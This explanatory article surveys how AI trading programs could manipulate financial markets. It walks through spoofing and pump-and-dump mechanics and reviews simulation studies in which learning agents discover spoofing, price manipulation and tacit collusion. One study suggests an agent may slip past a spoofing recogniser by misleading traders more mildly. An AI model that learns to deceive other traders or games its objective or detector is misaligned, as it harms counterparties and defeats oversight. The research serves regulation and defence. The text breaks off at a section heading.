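# Market manipulation by AI systems and the stability of financial markets

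## What market manipulation is and where AI comes in

Market manipulation is conduct that gives other traders a false picture of an asset's price, supply or demand, usually for profit. Manipulators have long used rumours and sham purchases, and since trading went electronic they have also used orders they never meant to carry out. Most countries with a stock exchange forbid it. Two kinds of artificial intelligence might now manipulate a market without anyone telling them to. One kind learns by trial and error which trades make money. The other is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, connected to news, social media and a brokerage account. The harm might be limited to the people who traded at false prices, or it might spread to the financial system as a whole.

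### Orders, prices and liquidity

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell, with prices and quantities. The book for an imaginary share might look like this:

| Offers to buy | Offers to sell |
|---|---|
| 1,500 shares at 10.00 | 400 shares at 10.02 |
| 2,000 shares at 9.99 | 600 shares at 10.03 |
| 2,500 shares at 9.98 | 3,000 shares at 10.05 |

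A buyer who wants 1,000 shares at once takes the 400 at 10.02 and the 600 at 10.03. The buyer pays an average of 10.026, and the cheapest remaining offer is now 10.05. Price impact is how far a trade of a given size moves the price. Liquidity is how much people can trade quickly without moving the price much. With 50,000 shares on offer at 10.02, the same purchase would not have moved the price. In an obscure cryptocurrency, a purchase of similar value might move the price by several per cent, which is one reason manipulators like obscure assets.

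Traders also use the order book to predict prices. If the offers to buy far outnumber the offers to sell, the price will probably rise. In 2022, the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, asked high-speed trading firms how their programs worked. The AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* reports that the firms' models forecast prices mainly from the state of the order book and did not analyze the underlying business. Anyone who can change how the book looks can therefore change the forecasts.

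### By trades, by orders, by information

Trade-based manipulation means buying or selling in order to move the price, and it is hard to profit from on its own. Someone who bought the 1,000 shares above for 10,026 and immediately sold them to the best bidder would receive 10,000, a loss of 26, because price impact works against the manipulator both when buying and when selling. The manipulator therefore needs another way to profit. One way is to hold a second contract whose payout depends on the share's closing price, and accept a small loss on the shares for a larger gain on the contract. Another is to exploit feedback traders, who buy because the price has risen and sell because it has fallen. A manipulator can buy first, wait for these traders to push the price up, and then sell to them.

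Spoofing is manipulation through orders that the trader intends to cancel, placed so that others misjudge supply or demand. For example, a trader with 1,000 shares to sell in the book above could honestly get 10.00 a share. Instead, the trader first enters orders to buy 20,000 shares at 9.98 and 9.99, just behind the best bid, where nobody is likely to sell into them soon. Visible demand jumps from 6,000 shares to 26,000, against 4,000 on offer. Other traders conclude that the price is about to rise. Some buy the lowest-priced shares on offer, others raise their bids, and the best bid climbs from 10.00 to 10.03. The trader sells the 1,000 shares at 10.03, making 30 more than in an honest sale, and cancels the orders for 20,000. The buyers lose money when the false demand disappears and the price slips back.

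A gain of 30 is small, but a program can repeat the trick all day. The risk is that a large seller arrives before the spoofer cancels the order, leaving the spoofer with 20,000 unwanted shares worth about 200,000. Cancelling orders is normal. Market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell at quoted prices, do it constantly as prices change, and only the intention behind an order distinguishes theirs from the spoofer's.

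The remaining method influences what people believe about the asset itself. In a pump-and-dump, the manipulator buys an asset, promotes it to raise its price, and then sells to people who believed the promotion. This depends more on having an audience than on skill with the order book.

### Programs that learn and programs that write

The trading programs in the AFM's survey used supervised learning, in which a model learns from many past examples to forecast the next price. A programmer writes the rule for acting on the forecast, such as buying when the model forecasts a rise. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and repeats those that earn more reward. The programmer supplies a list of permitted actions and a measure of success, such as profit at the end of the session, and runs the program in a simulation or a real market. Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning,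 keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each situation and updates it after every attempt. A learning agent is a program that chooses its own actions and changes its strategy with experience.

Such an agent could learn spoofing by accident. Suppose it has 1,000 shares to sell and is also allowed to place and cancel offers to buy. At some point it places a few of these offers by chance, the price rises slightly, and it sells for more than usual. In Q-learning, the value of an action includes the value of what it makes possible afterwards, so the entry for "place offers to buy while holding shares to sell" goes up, although the table does not record why the price rose or that anyone was misled.

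A language-model agent is a large language model with tools that let it read, write, post and place orders. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) divides such a system into four layers, which take in data, reason about it, form a strategy, and execute trades under some form of control. A person can direct the agent in ordinary language ("grow this account"). Its training text probably includes accounts of famous frauds, so it need not rediscover spoofing through thousands of trials. Unlike a Q-learning table, it can also write persuasively, which makes it possible for software to carry out manipulation by information.

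### Who, if anyone, intends it

AI can be involved in market manipulation to three degrees. At the lowest, a person intends to manipulate and uses AI as a tool, perhaps to write a thousand posts in different voices or to time fake orders better. Michael Wellman, a professor at the University of Michigan, thinks this is likely. In *AI expert warns of algo-based market manipulation*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, he reasons that manipulation is already common and that manipulators will use the latest tools.

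At the next degree, nobody intends manipulation, but a single agent learns it because it is profitable. The AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) treats this as a case of specification gaming, in which a program satisfies the letter of its objective in a way its designers did not want. The regulator warns that adding a penalty for bad conduct to the objective may not solve the problem, because later training can weaken the safeguard. In its earlier survey, the AFM had already judged that a trading program based on reinforcement learning would likely learn to manipulate if other programs in the market could be fooled and fooling them was profitable. It based that judgement partly on conversations with academics, and none of the surveyed firms had a program that had learned to manipulate.

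At the highest degree, several agents arrive at the conduct together. The main example is tacit collusion, in which traders or firms act like a cartel without agreement or communication. Suppose one agent offers a better price and its rivals match it at once. They all earn less, so each learns to stop offering better prices. According to the AFM, trading costs then stay higher than they would be under real competition. Tacit collusion fits the definition of manipulation less closely than spoofing does, because every order may be genuine. The price is still misleading, since it looks competitive when it isn't.

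A safeguard against one of these may do nothing to prevent another. An agent with a strict rule against placing orders it plans to cancel can still write posts for a fraudster or tacitly collude with its rivals.

### Losses to victims and risks to the system

In the spoofing example, the spoofer gained 30 at the expense of some buyers. Even a fraud that ruins thousands of households can leave payments, lending and insurance working as before. Systemic risk is the risk that trouble spreads until the financial system can no longer provide these services to the wider economy. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes a stable system as one that keeps supplying vital services and absorbs shocks instead of amplifying them. The Bank also distinguishes weaknesses in individual firms from weaknesses in the system, because firms that each manage their own risks well can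 still do damage if they all react in the same way.

Debt often amplifies a fall in prices. Suppose a fund owns bonds worth 100 and borrowed 90 to buy them, so 10 is its own money. If the bonds lose 5 per cent, the fund's own money halves to 5, and it must sell bonds worth 45 to get back to the old ratio of ten to one. If many funds do this at once, prices fall further and force more selling, which is known as a fire sale. So for manipulation to become systemic, a false price would have to reach indebted holders, or do lasting damage to trust, in a market that the economy depends on, such as government bonds rather than a joke cryptocurrency. The Bank has also suggested that trading models might learn to encourage crises because they profit from them.

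Manipulation is one of several worries about AI and financial stability, and the others have different causes. Herding occurs when firms use the same models or data, take the same positions and all try to exit them at once. According to the Bank of England, market participants asked by the International Monetary Fund about generative AI put herding and market concentration at the top of their list of risks. Reliance on a few suppliers is dangerous because one failure can affect many firms. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused computer outages around the world and interrupted some banking and payment services. Model error in widely used software can lead many lenders to misjudge the same risk, much as lenders collectively mispriced debt before 2008. None of these problems requires deception. A cyberattack is deliberate, but the attacker breaks into a system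 or corrupts it, whereas a manipulator can use orders, trades and posts that any customer could make.

The categories overlap. Someone who plants false claims on a forum because trading models use its posts as input is both poisoning data and manipulating a market. The AFM argues that surveillance, the search of trading records for signs of abuse, will have to extend to the data that models use. Herding also makes manipulation more rewarding, since one false signal can influence many programs at once.

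### AI trading by late 2026

The AFM's 2022 survey covered only four large Dutch firms that trade with their own money. Its summary, *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms*, reports that between 80 and 100 per cent of their programs for shares and futures contained some machine learning, often with hundreds or thousands of inputs. None used reinforcement learning, although most of the firms thought it promising. Programmers had set in advance how the programs would respond to each forecast, so the programs were much more likely to be misled by spoofing than to devise it themselves.

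By April 2026 the AFM reported that firms might use self-learning programs for particular jobs such as executing large orders, but that fully autonomous trading by AI agents was "not widespread". *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that human traders agree, citing the danger of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships. Their own jobs are at stake, though, and some of their bosses sound less sure. One quoted in Risk.net's *AI could shrink trader roles* wonders about replacing ten traders with eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager. *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) found large American banks giving agents real work, including in trading and in managing the banks' own cash. Large hedge funds have mostly kept language models to reading, flagging and drafting,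 according to the McCombs School of Business' *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, and one of them, Bridgewater, requires a portfolio manager to sign off on any trade its system suggests. In a survey covered in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026), nearly half of the firms had generative AI in production, but with little autonomy.

Ordinary customers have been able to go further. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) lists the American launches by the brokerage Public in March, Robinhood in May, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the lender SoFi in June. By then, members of Congress were asking the securities regulator who would be responsible for the agents' mistakes. Robinhood (2026) let customers connect agents of their choice to a separate account, at first only to trade shares. An agent could use only the money in that account,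 and the customer could disconnect it at any time. The company said it does not control, supervise or monitor these agents. In August, Scalable Capital became the first European bank to open its investment platform to outside assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, according to PYMNTS's *Retail Investing Opens Up to AI Assistants* (2026).

Robinhood then built agents into its own service. Customers can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026). They approve each order by default, but *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that they will soon be able to let an agent trade alone from a separate account. Charles Schwab, by contrast, blocks agents that try to log in to clients' accounts, according to *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client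 accounts* (Cohen, 2026).

So the agents with the most freedom mostly trade small sums, and one of them acting alone would barely move the price of a heavily traded share. It could have more effect on a thinly traded asset, and thousands of agents running on the same two or three models could have more effect together. Professional firms have the money and speed to move prices, but public information suggests that they still tightly limit what their programs can do. How tightly is hard to know from outside, because trading firms guard their methods and the AFM's count of reinforcement learning, zero out of four, dates from 2022.

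## Experiments in which one trading program learns to manipulate prices

None of the firms in the AFM's survey had a program that had taught itself to manipulate, so the evidence that this is possible comes from simulated markets and mathematical models. The studies differ mainly in how much of the manipulation the researchers supplied. Some researchers gave the program a ready-made manipulation strategy and worked out when it would be profitable. Others gave it only ordinary orders to place and a measure of profit, which is a better test of whether manipulation can arise without anyone intending it.

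### Two early models

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) represents a trader's portfolio as a position on a small grid. Each square stands for a different holding of two futures contracts, and the trader wants to reach one particular square. Another square is blocked because too few people are trading the contract the trader would need. Most moves carry a penalty of 1. The trader can buy and sell honestly or make "manipulative" versions of the same moves, which use a fake order to shift the obstacle. From one starting square, the manipulative trader reached the target in two moves and the honest trader in four.

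The researchers then tried two deterrents. With fines of up to 4.53 on manipulative moves, the best strategy was honest in every square. Making spoofing unreliable worked less well, and it remained among the best choices in several squares even when it shifted the obstacle only one time in ten. But the model fines every manipulative move, and a regulator who caught only one in ten would need a fine about ten times as large. The study also has more to do with incentives than with learning, because the researchers programmed in both the fake order and its effect, chose a grid on which manipulation could be optimal, and calculated the best strategy with a method that uses the known odds of every outcome.

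In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) gave a trading program no manipulation strategy to start from. The program could buy one share, sell one share or do nothing, 800 times in a row. Mizuta used a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps the best of many candidate solutions, recombines them and makes random changes. Each round tested 10,000 candidate lists of trades in a simulated market with 900 other traders. The 400 most profitable lists survived, and recombined or altered lists replaced most of the others. After 1,500 rounds, the most profitable list resembled a pump-and-dump, except that the program raised the price by buying shares instead of promoting them. It bought heavily at the start. The price kept rising after the program slowed its buying, because the other traders expected recent price changes to continue,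 and the program then sold to them at a higher price.

Mizuta repeated the search with a backtest, the usual way to evaluate a trading strategy, in which the program trades against a fixed record of prices. Its trades could no longer move the price, and it just bought while the share was cheap. So a program can learn to profit from moving prices only if the market it trains in reacts to its trades. A firm is fairly safe from this if it trains its program only on historical prices, but not if it uses a responsive simulator or the real market.

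Mizuta ran a single search, and every trial used the same 900 traders and the same random numbers, so the program in effect memorized a trading schedule that worked on those traders. They were also easy to influence, since Mizuta let the weight on past price changes go up to 100 and the weight on the share's underlying value only up to 1. Mizuta correctly argues that one success is enough to show that a program can learn to manipulate prices, but it doesn't show how often this would happen.

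### An agent that learned to spoof

The program in Mizuta's market could not leave an order waiting and then cancel it, so it could not have learned to spoof. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, gave a Q-learning agent the ability to cancel waiting orders. The simulated market contained 1,000 traders who ignored the order book and traded on their own private estimates of the share's value. Ten very fast traders predicted the next price movement from the order book, much like the Dutch firms' programs.

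The agent knew a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it held shares, whether it had open orders and whether it could sell at its target profit. It chose among six actions:

- buy a set number of shares at once, at whatever price was available
- offer to buy a set number slightly below the current price
- sell all its shares
- cancel its open orders
- cancel them and enter new ones near the current price
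- do nothing

The agent's reward was the dollar gain or loss when it sold its shares, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange. Neither the reward nor the list of actions mentioned spoofing. The agent trained for ten simulated days, and Byrd then measured its profit over ten more.

Byrd also built a recogniser, a neural network that rates a sequence of orders from 0 (innocent) to 1 (spoofing), and compared four versions of the agent:

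| Version of the agent | Recogniser's average score | Agent's daily profit ($) | Daily result of a typical order-book reader ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can only buy at once, sell or do nothing | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 |
| Has all six actions | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 |
| Has all six, recogniser reduces its reward | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 |
| Has all six, recogniser steers its choices | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 |

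With all six actions, the agent made about 150 times as much as the restricted version, and the recogniser scored its orders close to those of a hand-written spoofing program, which scored 0.842. The table shows results for the agent when it bid for 2,500 shares at a time. It did better when it bid for 1,500, earning about $121,000 a day. It occasionally had enormous losses, probably when somebody accepted its fake bids.

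The figures seem to be averages per trader, because gains and losses across the whole market cancel out only on that assumption. If so, the ten order-book readers together lost about $7 million a day to the unrestricted agent's activity, and the agent kept less than 1 per cent of it. Nearly all the rest went to the thousand traders who ignored the order book, whom the fast traders could no longer exploit. A spoofer's profit can therefore be much smaller than its victims' losses.

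Before training the agent, Byrd wrote a spoofing rule from the same six actions to check that spoofing would be profitable. The agent still had to find the sequence by trial and error, but Byrd had already made sure that a profitable one existed.

### Putting the recogniser into the reward

Byrd generated 2.6 million sequences of twenty order messages, about 3 per cent of them from a hand-written spoofer, and trained the recogniser on about 1.7 million. The recogniser's only inputs were whether each message placed or cancelled an order and whether the order was to buy or sell. It misclassified 37 of about 520,000 sequences that were not used in training.

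One way to use the recogniser is to shrink the agent's reward. Whenever the agent sells at a profit, the training program multiplies the reward by one minus the recogniser's score for the last twenty messages. If the agent makes $1,000 and those messages score 0.9, its reward is 100. In the other method, before the agent acts, the program adds each possible action to the agent's recent history, scores the result with the recogniser, and makes the agent less likely to choose actions that would complete a suspicious pattern.

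Either method cut the agent's profit by about two-thirds compared with the unrestricted version in the table. It still earned about fifty times as much as the restricted agent, and the catastrophic losses disappeared. Byrd concludes that the agent stayed profitable without learning to spoof.

The order-book readers' losses make this doubtful. Each still lost around $84,000 to $86,000 a day, nearly fifty times as much as when the agent had no bids to cancel. Byrd counts behaviour as spoofing if the recogniser gives it a high score, but the recogniser was trained only on variations of one hand-written script. The agent may have found a milder way to mislead the same traders, one that didn't match the script. Byrd acknowledges that the method can inhibit only what the recogniser detects, a weakness that would also matter if firms used recognisers for surveillance.

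### Would Nasdaq teach a program to spoof?

In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2023), Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas studied whether a trading program would learn to manipulate prices in real order books. They calculated the best possible strategy for a market maker instead of training an agent, reasoning that a program that learns well will arrive at that strategy. The result therefore covers many learning methods, but it assumes that the learning succeeds.

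The market maker in their model can place a small order at the best price, place a large one and withdraw it before the next step, trade immediately, or do nothing. A large bid followed by an offer to sell counts as a spoof, but no single action does. The program's reward is its change in wealth minus αq², where q is the number of shares it holds (or owes) and α sets the strength of the penalty for that position.

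Spoofing can be profitable in this model because the balance of bids and offers in the order book affects how quickly an order trades. In Nasdaq data for Apple from April 2023, an offer to sell at the best price had a 19 per cent chance of trading within a second when bids far outweighed offers, and a 10 per cent chance when offers far outweighed bids. A market maker that wants to sell shares can therefore gain by placing spoof bids first.

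Cartea and colleagues proved that there is always some range of α for which the best strategy includes spoofing if two main conditions hold. Offers to sell must trade more readily than bids when bids dominate the book, and bids must trade more readily than offers when offers dominate. All six large technology stocks they examined met these conditions. The more willing a program is to hold shares, the more often it spoofs, because it matters less if somebody accepts the large order. A programmer who adjusts α to set the program's tolerance for risk might not realize that α also determines whether the program manipulates prices. A narrower gap between the best bid and the best offer shrinks the range of α that leads to spoofing.

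The model understates the spoofer's risk, because only one share of the large order can ever trade, so the program can't end up with thousands of unwanted shares. García Arenas (2025) extends the work in a doctoral thesis, *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, and finds that manipulation can still arise when two units can trade, though the risk is still much smaller than in a real spoof. In the original calculations for Amazon, spoofing was worthwhile only where the program was better off if somebody accepted its large order, because it could then resell quickly. The thesis doesn't class this as spoofing, because García Arenas reserves the word for cases where the trader hopes that the order won't trade. The distinction matters for any law that depends on the intention to cancel.

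### Why the shape of price impact matters

Manipulating prices through real trades normally loses money, but a side bet can make up the loss. Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, used deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network in place of a table, to produce strategies for a trader whose gains depended partly on a published benchmark price. Manipulation reduced the trader's market profits but increased its gains from the benchmark by more, at the expense of investors on the other side of the benchmark.

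A manipulator who has no side bet and no trend-followers to exploit must profit from price impact itself. Suppose a share trades at 100, a trade of v shares moves the price by the square root of v, and each trade takes place at the new price. The manipulator buys nine shares one at a time. Each purchase raises the price by 1, so the manipulator pays 101, then 102, up to 109, for a total of 945. The manipulator then sells all nine at once. The square root of nine is three, so the price falls only to 106 and the sale brings in 954, for a profit of 9.

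If the impact instead equals v, the nine purchases still cost 945, but the sale pushes the price down by nine, back to 100, and brings in 900, so the manipulator loses 45. No other schedule would make a profit, because under this rule every round trip loses half the sum of the squares of its trade sizes, which here is half of 9 + 81.

Under the square-root rule, several small trades move the price further than one large trade of the same total size. The manipulator can therefore push the price up with small purchases and sell in one block without pushing it all the way down again. The plan fails in the opposite order, since buying nine shares at once costs 927 and selling them one at a time brings in only 882. The original plan also loses 2 with four shares instead of nine, so a learning agent that experimented only with small positions would conclude that it doesn't work.

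### A learning agent and a rival with the right formula

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, tested whether an agent could find such a strategy without knowing the rule. They cite many studies in which the impact of individual trades grows less than proportionally with size, as in the square-root example. In their model, a purchase of v shares permanently raises the market price by θ × v^δ, with δ between 0 and 1, and random noise also moves the price. The buyer pays the previous price plus κ × v, so larger purchases cost more per share. Sales work the same way in reverse. The agent starts with no shares, trades 21 times and must finish with none.

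The experiments set δ to 0.1, which makes the price-impact curve very flat. A trade of 15 shares moves the price about 1.3 times as far as a trade of one share, compared with 3.9 times under the square-root rule. This flatness favours manipulation, and the most profitable position shrinks as δ rises towards 1.

The agent used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which can choose any trade size within a range, whereas a Q-learning table needs a short list of possible actions. DDPG uses two neural networks. The "actor" takes the time, the price and the agent's current holding and proposes a trade, and the "critic" estimates how much reward will follow. During training, the program randomly varies the proposed trades, corrects the critic's estimates using the rewards that follow, and adjusts the actor to propose trades with higher estimated rewards. After 500 practice sessions, the agent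 had settled on buying moderate amounts for 20 steps and selling everything at the last step.

Its rival knew the correct formula but had to estimate θ, κ and δ from a sample of simulated orders before calculating a plan. The researchers tried each approach 1,000 times at three levels of volatility, the size of the random price movements. Average profits, in ten-thousandths of the model's currency unit, were:

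| Approach | High volatility | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan with two trading speeds, true values known | 32 | 14 | 13 |
| Best plan found with any speeds, true values known | 48 | 25 | 23 |
| Plan based on estimates from 500 orders | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |
| Plan based on estimates from 5,000 orders | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |
| DDPG agent after 500 sessions | 11 | 5 | 5 |

Estimation errors led the rival to choose bad trades. At medium volatility, 500 orders gave an average estimate for δ of 0.79, when the true value was 0.1. An estimate that high makes the market look almost proportional, so the rival takes too small a position. Underestimating κ probably does more damage, because trading then looks nearly free and the rival makes huge trades at their true cost. The agent learned directly from its rewards instead of estimating these parameters. At medium volatility, it made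 a small but statistically significant profit, while the rival roughly broke even with ten times as much data. At low volatility, 5,000 orders were enough for good estimates, and the rival outperformed the agent.

The high-volatility case is the realistic one, since Tsaknaki and colleagues based it on Microsoft's shares. None of the profits in that column is statistically distinguishable from zero, even for a trader who knows everything about the market. The expected profit of a fixed plan doesn't depend on volatility in this model, so the opportunity still exists, but it would take tens of thousands of attempts to distinguish the profit from luck. Each attempt is assumed to take 0.39 of a trading day, so this would require decades of trading in one share, although a large firm could spread its attempts over many shares.

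The agent also had less to discover than the title suggests. Its reward at each step was the price multiplied by the amount bought, minus a cost for large trades, so buying itself earned a reward. When the researchers reversed the sign, the agent sold first instead, which is equally profitable in this model. The agent had to finish with no holdings, which forced the closing sale, so it only had to learn how much to buy at each step. A reward equal to the cash gained or lost would have been a harder test.

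### Manipulators by design

In some studies, the program called a manipulator does not actually manipulate prices. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained three kinds of agent on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. The one they call the manipulator trades a lot because it receives a bonus in proportion to how much it trades. It trains alone, on past prices that its trades cannot change, so it cannot mislead anyone.

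This agent had the fewest spells of heavy losses, but its spells lasted longest, and Aldridge and colleagues suggest that surveillance might need to give priority to unusually high turnover. The experiment does little to support this advice, though it may be good. They ran each set-up once, compared the results by eye, and describe the findings as motivation for later tests. *Conceptualization and experimentation of asset market with price manipulation* (2026) uses a fixed script instead of a learning program as its manipulator. The script buys ten shares and sells them later, which can help researchers study how other traders respond, but it cannot show whether a program would come up with manipulation itself.

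### Rivals who adapt

*The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a proposal for supervising AI in finance, concludes from simulation studies that spoofing by agents "arises often". The simulations can't establish how often, because researchers mostly chose markets in which manipulation could be profitable. Their simulated victims are also unrealistically passive. In Byrd's simulation, the traders that read the order book lose hundreds of thousands of dollars a day but keep using the same rule. A real trading firm would change its program, perhaps before a learning agent learned that fooling it was profitable.

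But real traders have not adapted well enough to make spoofing pointless. Byrd cites evidence of widespread spoofing on the Korea Exchange, and 16 cases that the American futures regulator brought and resolved in 2020, one of them for $920 million. Traders could protect themselves completely by ignoring the order book, but they would lose the information in its honest orders. If they only become more sceptical, manipulation may survive, since Cartea and colleagues found that their conditions still hold when a large order sometimes fails to tilt the book, provided that it has a meaningful effect on the odds. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, applied a model of the spoofer's expected gain to orders from four days in December 2024. They found that 31 per cent of large orders could have spoofed the market,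 though the traders who placed them were not necessarily trying to.

The objection is stronger against the claim that a program would discover manipulation in a live market. Unlike a human spoofer, who knows the trick beforehand, a learning agent has to infer it from noisy profits, at its own expense, while its victims change their behaviour. Training in a simulator avoids that difficulty, but an agent that has learned to spoof gullible simulated traders may continue after its owner connects it to a real exchange. It can mislead people there even if the spoofing is no longer profitable. Some of the traders it meets may also be learning agents.

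## Experiments in which several trading programs learn to collude and create bubbles

Economists studied learning programs as sellers before they studied them as traders. According to the survey *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), Calvano and colleagues found in 2020 that Q-learning programs setting prices for rival sellers could learn to keep prices high. If one program undercut the others, their response made undercutting unprofitable. Tacit collusion of this kind should be harder among traders, who see only a market price that reflects everyone's orders, than among sellers, who can usually see what their rivals charge.

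In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether trading programs could learn to collude. The programs did so in two different ways, one of which involves no reaction to rivals. The economists then gave their programs the ability to plan ahead, and these programs learned to create price bubbles together.

### A market with two informed traders

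In each period of the simulation, a new asset comes to market, trades once, and pays out its true value. The economists have in mind an option or futures contract that is about to expire. The true value averages 1 and varies from period to period. Four kinds of trader take part:

- Informed speculators, two of them in the main experiments, know the true value before they trade. The learning programs play this role.
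- Noise traders buy or sell at random, for reasons that have nothing to do with the asset's value, such as a need for cash.
- Information-insensitive investors ignore news about the asset. They buy when its price is below the long-run average and sell when it is above. Pension funds that hedge and small investors who follow charts might behave like this. In the main experiments they buy 5 more units for every 0.01 that the price falls.
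- A market maker sees the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders, but not who placed which, and sets the price. It tries to avoid holding the asset itself and to keep the price close to the true value. In the main experiments the first aim dominates.

Suppose the true value is 2. The speculators want to buy at any price below that, but every 500 units they buy between them raise the price by about 1, so each one's purchases make the asset dearer for both. Leaving noise aside, the model's formulas give these results:

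| Units bought by the two speculators | Price | First one's profit | Second one's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 and 167 (competition) | 1.67 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| 125 and 125 (cartel) | 1.50 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 188 and 125 (the first breaks ranks) | 1.63 | 70.3 | 46.9 |

Under competition, neither speculator could earn more by changing only its own order. A cartel would buy less and earn more, but either member could then gain another 7.8 by buying 188 units, which would reduce the other's profit by 15.6. A cartel therefore needs something to stop its members from doing this.

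### How the programs learn

Each program has a Q-learning table with a row for every situation and a column for each of 15 order sizes. A situation consists of the last price, the last asset's true value and the current asset's true value. There are 3,100 of these combinations, and therefore 46,500 entries. After each period, the program updates the entry for the order it has just placed:

Q(s, x) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, x) + α × [π + ρ × max Q(s′, x′)]

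Here s is the situation the program was in, x is the order it placed, and Q(s, x) is its estimate of the profit from that order plus all later profits. The profit it actually made is π, and the next situation is s′. The term max Q(s′, x′) is the highest estimate for s′ over all possible orders x′. The discount factor ρ is 0.95, so a profit in the next period counts slightly less than the same profit now. The forgetting rate α is 0.01 and determines how far one result moves the estimate.

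Suppose the old entry is 1,080, the profit is 50, and the highest entry for the next situation is also 1,080. The part in square brackets is 50 + 0.95 × 1,080 = 1,076, and the entry falls to 1,079.96.

At first the programs chose most of their orders at random. Over time they did this less and more often placed the order with the highest entry. Each order size was tried at random about 1.3 million times. Runs lasted between 20 million and 50 billion periods, ending only when no program's strategy had changed for a million periods. Dou and colleagues repeated every experiment 1,000 times. The programs contained no reference to rivals and could communicate only through their effect on the price.

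When there was almost no noise trading, the programs' profits ended up about three-quarters of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. This was only about 10 per cent more than competition would have given them, because two competing traders already earn most of what a cartel would earn. In the table above, the difference is 12.5 per cent. The gain from collusion grows with the number of traders, and by the same formulas, nine traders in a cartel would each earn almost 2.8 times as much as nine competitors. But collusion also becomes harder. When Dou and colleagues raised the number of programs towards nine, profits moved back towards the competitive level once there were four or more.

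### Punishment in a quiet market

When there is little noise, the last price is a good indication of how the other program traded. If the price moved most of the way to the true value, at least one program placed a large order. If it moved only moderately, both programs placed smaller orders.

The programs learn this by trial and error, not by reasoning. Early in training, large orders earn the most because the opponent is still trading at random, so both programs keep placing them as the random phase fades. Their orders then push the price close to the true value, profits shrink, and the entries for large orders gradually fall. After a moderate price move, the entries for small orders eventually become the highest. If both programs place small orders, the next price move is also moderate, so the situation repeats, with good profits each time. After a strong price move, large orders remain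 the best choice.

Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. Green and Porter described it in 1984 as a way for firms to sustain a cartel when they cannot see what the other members do. Members limit competition until the price crosses some threshold, then compete hard for a while. The prospect of that costly period discourages them from cheating.

Dou and colleagues checked for this pattern by interfering with trained programs. When they forced one program to trade more aggressively for a single period, it gained and its rival lost. In the next period both programs traded aggressively and earned less than usual. The economists also added unexpected noise orders of different sizes. An order worth 0.25 per cent of a typical speculator's order had no effect. Orders worth 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent all produced about the same burst of aggressive trading, which was much weaker one period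 later. This suggests that an order triggers the response only above a certain size. The best evidence comes from another test, in which the programs trained without information about the last price. They didn't learn to punish, and their extra profit disappeared.

The programs' profits in the quiet market also rose as the economists raised ρ from 0.05 to 0.95, giving future profits more weight. The theory predicts this, since the threat of future punishment cannot deter a trader that ignores future profits.

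### Bad luck in a noisy market

When noise traders place large orders, the last price carries little information about the other program, and price-trigger strategies stop working. The programs still earned about as much as in the quiet market. Dou and colleagues attribute this to "over-pruning", in which a program drops a good option because of a few bad results.

Suppose that in some situation the entry for a large order is 1,080.0 and the entry for a smaller one is 1,079.5. The program places the large order to buy. Noise traders happen to buy at the same time, the price jumps, and the program loses 40. By the formula, the large order's entry falls to 1,079.06. The smaller order now has the higher entry, so the program switches to it. The large order's entry stays too low until the program tries that order again at random, which it does less and less often.

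If the noise traders had sold and the program had made 150, the entry would have risen to 1,080.96. That estimate would also have been wrong, but the program would have kept placing the large order, and later results would have brought the estimate back down. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck. It affects large orders most, because a given price movement costs more on a larger order. Both programs learn to place smaller orders, as a cartel would, so both earn more. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of the price-trigger strategies.

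Longer training would not necessarily solve this problem. With α fixed at 0.01, half the weight in each estimate comes from the last 69 results, so luck never averages out completely. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that α would have to shrink towards zero for the estimates to settle on the true values. They kept it fixed partly because people who use these programs often do the same.

The tests on trained programs support this explanation. When one program was forced to trade aggressively in the noisy market, the other did not respond, even though it had lost money. Changing ρ made little difference. More noise increased profits in the noisy market but reduced them in the quiet one.

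Profits are therefore highest when noise is very low or very high. Accounts differ slightly on what happens in between. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum in Sintra, Goldstein writes that the programs collude at low and high noise "but not in the middle". In the original study, profits dip in the middle but stay above the competitive level.

### Is timidity collusion?

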